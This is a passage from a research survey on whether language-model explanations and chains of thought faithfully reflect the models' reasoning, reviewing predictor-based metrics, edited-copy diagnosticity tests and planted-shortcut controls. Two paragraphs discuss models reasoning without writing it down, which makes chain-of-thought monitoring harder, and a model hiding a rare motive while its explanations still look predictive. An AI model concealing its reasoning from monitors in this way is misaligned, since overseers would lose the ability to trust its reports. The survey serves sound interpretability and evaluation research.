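These problems affect NSG less than they affect plain accuracy. A predictor's own knowledge raises its accuracy both with and without the explanation, so a predictor that ignored explanations would give an NSG of zero. A good explanation could therefore score too low, but a useless one would not score well. The explanation also concerns a different case from the one the predictor must judge, so it cannot simply state the answer. Poché and colleagues used predictors with at most 15 billion parameters and no reasoning, and stronger predictors may make better use of explanations.

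Tests with people remain the best check. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had both people and language models predict answers with and without self-explanations. Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive, though they cover only one kind of task.

### Do larger models explain themselves better?

The studies disagree about size partly because they measure different things on different models:

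| Study | Tasks | What counts as faithful | Models of known size | Trend with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel and colleagues | Entailment and common-sense questions | Mentioning inserted words that changed the answer, but not others | 0.5 to 110 billion parameters | Rises within families |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Film reviews and entailment | Editing a text so that the model reverses its own answer | 1 to over 70 billion | Rises strongly |
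| Mayne and colleagues | Records and traffic dilemmas | Helping a predictor with a related case | 0.6 to 32 billion | Rises, then levels off |

The studies agree that size matters among small open models. In the Qwen 3 family, NSG rose with each increase in size, from 11.0 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 33.9 at 14 billion and 35.6 at 32 billion. In the Gemma 3 family, it rose from 17.5 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 36.5 at 4 billion, and the two larger models scored slightly lower than that. Among commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8 per cent, ahead of both the cheaper Haiku and the more expensive Opus. Mayne and colleagues conclude that size stops mattering much above a modest level of capability.

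Levelling off is consistent with the 12-point rise in success per doubling of parameters that Kalyvas and colleagues found. Going from 1 to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which would add about 74 points at that rate. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the trend must flatten eventually.

In their study, the edits of larger models fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence. This may help explain why larger models do better, though better task and editing skills could also be the reason. Matching people was not enough, however, because when the prompt told models to identify the key evidence before editing, their edits matched the human marks better but reversed the models' own answers less often.

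The choice of baseline can reverse the trend. In one variant, Mayne and colleagues hid the original question and answer from the predictor in the no-explanation condition. The smallest Qwen model then showed the largest gain. It gave the same answer to nearly every question, so a predictor learned a lot from seeing one of its answers. That information is included in the variant's measured gain, whereas the usual baseline subtracts it.

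Two other studies found less benefit from size. Parcalabescu and Frank compared the words that influence an answer with those that influence its explanation, and their results were mixed, according to Mayne and colleagues. Matton and colleagues (2025) changed one concept in a question at a time and found that faithfulness declined as models grew. They also found that models were less faithful on ethical questions, which fits the low NSG on the traffic dilemmas. Gemma's explanations misled predictors on those dilemmas at every size, so a study that used mainly such questions could easily find no benefit from larger models.

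Models that differ in size can also differ in training. Mayne and colleagues tested copies of Olmo 3 that its developers had published from each stage of training. With the number of parameters fixed, NSG stayed flat or fell during the initial training on text, then rose overall during the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a comparison of finished models, the effect of better training can therefore look like an effect of size.

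### Reasoning that models do not write down

Larger models can score lower on tests of causal faithfulness, such as the 2023 experiment by Lanham and colleagues, because they need the written steps less. NSG does not penalise them for this, because an explanation can help a predictor whether or not it influenced the answer.

For every Qwen 3 model, the explanations written for users also gave a higher NSG than the chain of thought. Mayne and colleagues suggest that this is because only the explanation prompt asked for the important factors, and because the chains averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, which made the relevant parts harder to find. Giving models more time to reason raised NSG slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not clearly change it for GPT-5.2.

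The chain of thought may become less informative in future models. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing anything down when their initial training gives them lower perplexity, meaning they predict text more accurately. Some changes in architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve.

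Predicting behaviour does not require the chain of thought, so it would still work on a model that writes none. But these tests, like those with inserted words, give models no clear reason to mislead. A model hiding a motive that matters only in rare cases could omit it and still write explanations that predict its ordinary answers well. The omission would barely affect an average over 7,000 ordinary pairs.

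## Testing the faithfulness measures themselves

A faithfulness measure can rank explanation methods, or models, only if it scores faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. To check this, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know, but they normally don't know the true reasons for a model's answer.

Faithfulness measures can disagree about the same chain of thought. In one common test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and count a chain of thought as unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that many of these chains counted as faithful under other measures, more than half of them in some models. They argue that the hint test mislabels incomplete accounts as unfaithful, but the disagreement alone can't show which measure is right.

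Training models on the measures also leaves the measures' validity in doubt. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to score better on one measure, then checked their scores on the others. Among four measures that corrupt a chain of thought, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Random changes would produce improvements in about 36 of 72 cases. Sun and colleagues do not claim that any of the measures is valid.

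Human labels are another possible standard. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps. The experts called 52 per cent of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, and 23 per cent of those with right answers. A model can faithfully report bad reasoning, so the labels may partly reflect the reasoning's quality.

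### Two copies with different facts

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead tried to control the model's reasons. They gave two copies of a model different facts that lead to the same answer. For example, they told one copy that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both copies should say no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is then faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

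Their main technique, in-context editing, puts the new fact in the prompt with an instruction to use it. The two copies therefore have identical weights and differ only in what they read. There are four tasks:

| Task | Question | Facts given to one copy | Facts given to the other | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
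| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | France's capital is Lyon | France's capital is Paris | France |
| Counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | The dog is a fruit, the apple an animal | The apple is a fruit, the dog an animal | 2 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 3 | Baldwin has 4 | No |

In the analogy task, both copies also learn that Paris is a city in France. An explanation based on cities fits both copies, while one based on capitals is unfaithful to the copy that places the capital in Lyon.

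Diagnosticity is how often a measure scores the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one. For a measure $F$ and a set $Z$ of explanation pairs, with $u$ faithful and $v$ unfaithful:

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z} d(u,v)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if $F(u)>F(v)$, 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise, so random scores should give a diagnosticity of 0.5. Each comparison concerns one answer from one model, so a measure could have perfect diagnosticity on two models and still be useless for comparing them if all its values were higher on one than on the other.

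### The seven measures

The first preprint, from February 2025, tested seven measures, including the counterfactual test, which inserts words, and simulatability, with a small Llama model as the observer.

Parcalabescu and Frank's CC-SHAP uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation. It then measures how similar the two sets of contributions are, for example by their cosine similarity. If three tokens contribute 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to the answer and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to the explanation, the cosine similarity is 0.98. If they instead contribute 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to the explanation, it falls to 0.38. CC-SHAP works whether the model explains before or after answering.

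The other four measures come from Lanham and colleagues' 2023 work on chains of thought. Each corrupts the reasoning and checks the answer again:

- *Early answering* cuts the reasoning short, here after the first third.
- *Filler tokens* replaces every character with three dots.
- *Adding mistakes* has a helper model replace a word with its opposite.
- *Paraphrasing* has the helper model reword the text.

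If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change when the reasoning is cut, blanked out or made wrong, but not when the reasoning is reworded. The original tests record only whether the answer changed. Zaman and Srivastava also used a continuous score, $p-p'$, or $1-(p-p')$ for paraphrasing, where $p$ is the probability of the top answer with the intact reasoning and $p'$ is the probability of that same answer after the reasoning is altered.

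The published version of the paper omits the counterfactual test. That test changes the input and requires a new explanation, so it cannot score explanations prepared in advance.

### Which measures beat chance

These are the published diagnosticity scores, with Gemma-2-9B before the slash and Qwen-2.5-7B after it:

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
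| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.540 / 0.554 | 0.898 / 0.345 | 0.466 / 0.551 | 0.658 / 0.438 |
| Simulatability | 0.507 / 0.501 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.500 / 0.499 | 0.512 / 0.502 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.598 / 0.559 | 0.939 / 0.318 | 0.506 / 0.539 | 0.488 / 0.442 |
| Early answering | 0.838 / 0.756 | 0.859 / 0.534 | 0.724 / 0.566 | 0.435 / 0.468 |
| Filler tokens | 0.893 / 0.828 | 0.810 / 0.561 | 0.843 / 0.630 | 0.585 / 0.682 |
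| Adding mistakes | 0.427 / 0.534 | 0.639 / 0.590 | 0.579 / 0.614 | 0.402 / 0.542 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.525 / 0.556 | 0.430 / 0.535 | 0.385 / 0.425 | 0.525 / 0.448 |

Filler tokens is the only measure that scores significantly better than chance on every task with both models. Fifteen of the 56 scores are below chance (0.5). Zaman and Srivastava say that no other measure significantly beats chance on multi-hop reasoning, but CC-SHAP scores 0.658 on that task with Gemma when the explanation follows the answer. With 200 questions, that is more than four standard errors above 0.5.

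The preprint had concluded, more pessimistically, that all the measures often fail to beat a random baseline. Part of the difference comes from ties, which the preprint counted as failures. The simulatability observer nearly always made the same prediction with either explanation, so its score on Qwen's fact-checking task was 0.013 in the preprint and 0.501 in the published version. Neither score suggests that the observer can distinguish the explanations.

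The new treatment of ties also reduced the advantage of continuous scores. In the preprint, they did better than binary scores in all 16 comparisons on Qwen, by up to 0.816. In the published version, they do better in 12 of the 16, and the largest gain is 0.328, for filler tokens on fact-checking. A corruption seldom changes the answer, so a binary measure usually gives both explanations the same score, while a continuous one can still reflect a small change in probability. For paraphrasing, however, binary scores do better on three of the four tasks.

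### What the best measure compares

The preprint also used $|p-p'|$ instead of $p-p'$, which removed the direction of the change. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.90 after the faithful explanation, 0.80 after the unfaithful one, and 0.95 after a row of dots. The faithful explanation then scores higher than the unfaithful one with the sign (−0.05 against −0.15) but lower without it (0.05 against 0.15). Such cases would explain why the result for filler tokens on Gemma's fact-checking task rose from 0.280 in the preprint to 0.893 in the published version.

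The example also reveals a problem with the winning measure. The probability after the dots is the same for both explanations, so it cancels out of the comparison:

$$(p_u-p')-(p_v-p')=p_u-p_v$$

As long as both explanations lead to the same answer, the test only measures which one makes the model more confident, because the effect of the corruption cancels out. In the standard version the cancellation is approximate, because explanations of different lengths are replaced with different numbers of dots. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing every explanation with the same three filler tokens, which makes the cancellation exact. Diagnosticity improved on three of the four tasks.

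The high scores therefore show that a model tends to be more confident after an explanation that agrees with its prompt, but not that replacing a chain of thought with dots can detect reasoning the model never used. In practice, researchers apply the measure to chains for different questions, where $p'$ varies and does not cancel.

### Did the edits change the reasoning?

The test assumes that each copy uses its new fact, but a model can ignore a fact in its prompt. In the counting example, the apple and the grape are fruit, so a copy told otherwise would still answer 2 if it ignored the new fact. The test would then label the unfaithful explanation as faithful.

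To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the faithful explanation was more predictable than the unfaithful one under the edited model. It was in nearly all fact-checking pairs, less often in multi-hop reasoning and counting, and in under half of the analogy pairs. They attribute the analogy result to a conflict with well-known facts about capitals and call their in-context editing results for that task unreliable. CC-SHAP's analogy scores of 0.318 on Qwen and 0.939 on Gemma are therefore weak evidence of how well it measures faithfulness.

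Even a good result on this check is limited evidence. Including "Rihanna is a researcher" in a prompt makes those words more predictable later, whether or not the model uses the fact to answer. A more direct check would be to ask the model further questions whose answers depend on the edit. Such questions exist for other collections of edits, but Zaman and Srivastava judged that writing them for their tasks would take too much work.

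The second editing method, MEMIT, changes the weights in the layers that store facts, so the prompt no longer contains the supposed reason for the answer. On Qwen, it made the edits more reliable for analogies and counting but roughly halved their reliability for fact-checking. MEMIT could not edit the facts for multi-hop reasoning because they do not fit its template.

In the published paper, Zaman and Srivastava report no significant difference in diagnosticity between in-context editing and MEMIT except on fact-checking. The exception matters because in-context editing worked best on that task. In their preprint, they reported a correlation of 0.91 between the two methods' scores on fact-checking, but this depends on simulatability and the counterfactual test, which scored close to zero with both methods. Without those two measures, the correlation in the preprint's figures is −0.37. MEMIT's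 failed edits could explain this disagreement, so the comparison neither confirms nor refutes the fact-checking results.

The models also did not write most of the explanations themselves. Zaman and Srivastava used prepared sentences that state the edited fact, because the models' own explanations often left it out. When Qwen wrote its own fact-checking explanations in the preprint, the filler tokens measure scored 0.475, down from 0.824. The measure may have failed on realistic text, or the explanations may not have differed in faithfulness.

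### Planted shortcuts

Training a model to use a particular clue gives stronger evidence about its reasons. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, researchers at Google added artificial words to part of a training set and let those words determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- a single word, such as "#0" for negative or "#1" for positive
- one of those words, which counts only if a further special word is also present
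- both words, with the label depending on which comes first

They then tested the model on texts whose labels followed only the shortcut. Trained on the altered data, an LSTM and BERT got at least 99.7 per cent right. Trained on the original data, they got 50 per cent, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. An attribution method should therefore rank the planted words at the top. Precision is the share of top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut, counting one word for the single-word shortcut and two for the others. These are the results on short film reviews:

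| Method | LSTM: single / context / order | BERT: single / context / order |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, with an unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) reference | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 |

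The ranking of the two simple gradient methods reverses between the models. On BERT, the L2 gradient finds almost every planted word, but on the LSTM it finds only about half the words in a two-word shortcut. Gradient times input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. The researchers suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, but they did not test this.

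The LSTM result also conflicts with Atanasova and colleagues' removal test on e-SNLI, where InputXGradient did better on the LSTM with the L2 norm than with the signed mean. The tasks differ, but the conflict is a reason not to assume that a method good at finding influential words in ordinary text will also find a planted word.

Planted words are unusually strong clues, which is the main limitation of these tests. A method that finds "#0" may still miss an answer's dependence on many weak clues, or on something no single word expresses. Success on the single-word shortcut also doesn't reliably predict success on slightly harder cases. On the longer IMDB reviews, gradient times input applied to the LSTM had a precision of 1.00 for the single word and 0.35 for the word that needed a companion. The results come from one training run per model, so they don't show how much the precision varies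 between runs.

### Data with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used the opposite kind of control. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer ModernBERT on artificial texts of 20 tokens with random labels. The first dataset mixed full stops and commas, the second mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and the third put 20 different punctuation marks in random order. The models could learn nothing useful and performed at chance on new texts.

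For each text, Kamp and colleagues recorded the token that an attribution method ranked highest. With no useful signal, an unbiased method should choose each of the 20 positions equally often, and each kind of token about as often as it occurs. They measured departures from this using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows the results for the punctuation marks, pooled over ten training runs:

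| Method | Position bias: BERT | Position bias: ModernBERT | Lexical bias: BERT | Lexical bias: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Here ModernBERT's explanations are less biased than BERT's towards particular positions, but more biased towards particular marks. An exception is the plain gradient, which had a position bias of 0.66 on ModernBERT for the texts of full stops and commas, with a strong bias towards the first token.

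None of this showed up in the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. On the punctuation marks, every method, including the heavily biased plain gradient, scored between −0.07 and 0.01 on both measures. These classifiers had learned nothing, so removing words hardly changed their output.

Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the attribution methods and not from the models. The methods give different results for the same model, so they cannot all be accurate. But a classifier trained on random labels may still be slightly more sensitive to the first token than to the others. A gradient method that ranks that token highest would then be faithful to the model, even though the sensitivity is useless. The test also requires a top token from every method, although the most accurate explanation might be that no token mattered much.

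Passing this test is no evidence of faithfulness either, because random scores would pass it perfectly. In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the models on a learnable task, identifying whether sentences describe causes. Each text joined three sentences of the same class, and all six orders were included, so a method without position bias should select each position equally often. For texts about causes, LIME's position bias on ModernBERT was only 0.01, while a version of SHAP reached 0.11. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially when the text contained no causes.

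### Models of other sizes

None of these controls isolates the effect of model size well. The preprint compared instruction-tuned Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using the unsigned scores and counting ties as failures. On counting, the score for filler tokens fell from 0.330 to 0.195 to 0.084 as size increased, while the score for paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.847 to 0.936. These two trends could have a single cause, because a large change in probability indicates faithfulness under filler tokens, and a small one does under paraphrasing. If both corruptions changed the answer's probability less for the faithful explanation than for the unfaithful one, filler tokens would score low and paraphrasing high. On analogies, the score for paraphrasing fell from 0.711 at 7 billion parameters to 0.396 at 72 billion. Zaman and Srivastava found no consistent effect of size.

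Instruction tuning may matter more than size. Under the same scoring method, filler tokens received 0.824 on fact-checking for the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen, 0.299 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.442 for the 72-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model. Sun and colleagues also found large differences between models of similar size. Training on one corruption measure improved another in 75 per cent of cases for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 58 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

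The other two controls used much smaller models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* warns that its results may differ for models of a different size or depth. Its procedure would work on a larger open model, but researchers would have to train a new copy for each shortcut, and the result would describe only that copy. BERT and ModernBERT, with 110 and 149 million parameters, differ in pretraining and in how they encode position, so the contrast between them is not a size effect. A much larger model might also memorise the random labels and make confident guesses on new texts. Removing words could then change its output a lot, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness might no longer be close to zero.

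Of these controls, only in-context editing needs neither training nor access to the weights, so researchers could apply it to a commercial model. The continuous corruption measures would still need output probabilities and a way to make the model answer from an altered chain of thought.
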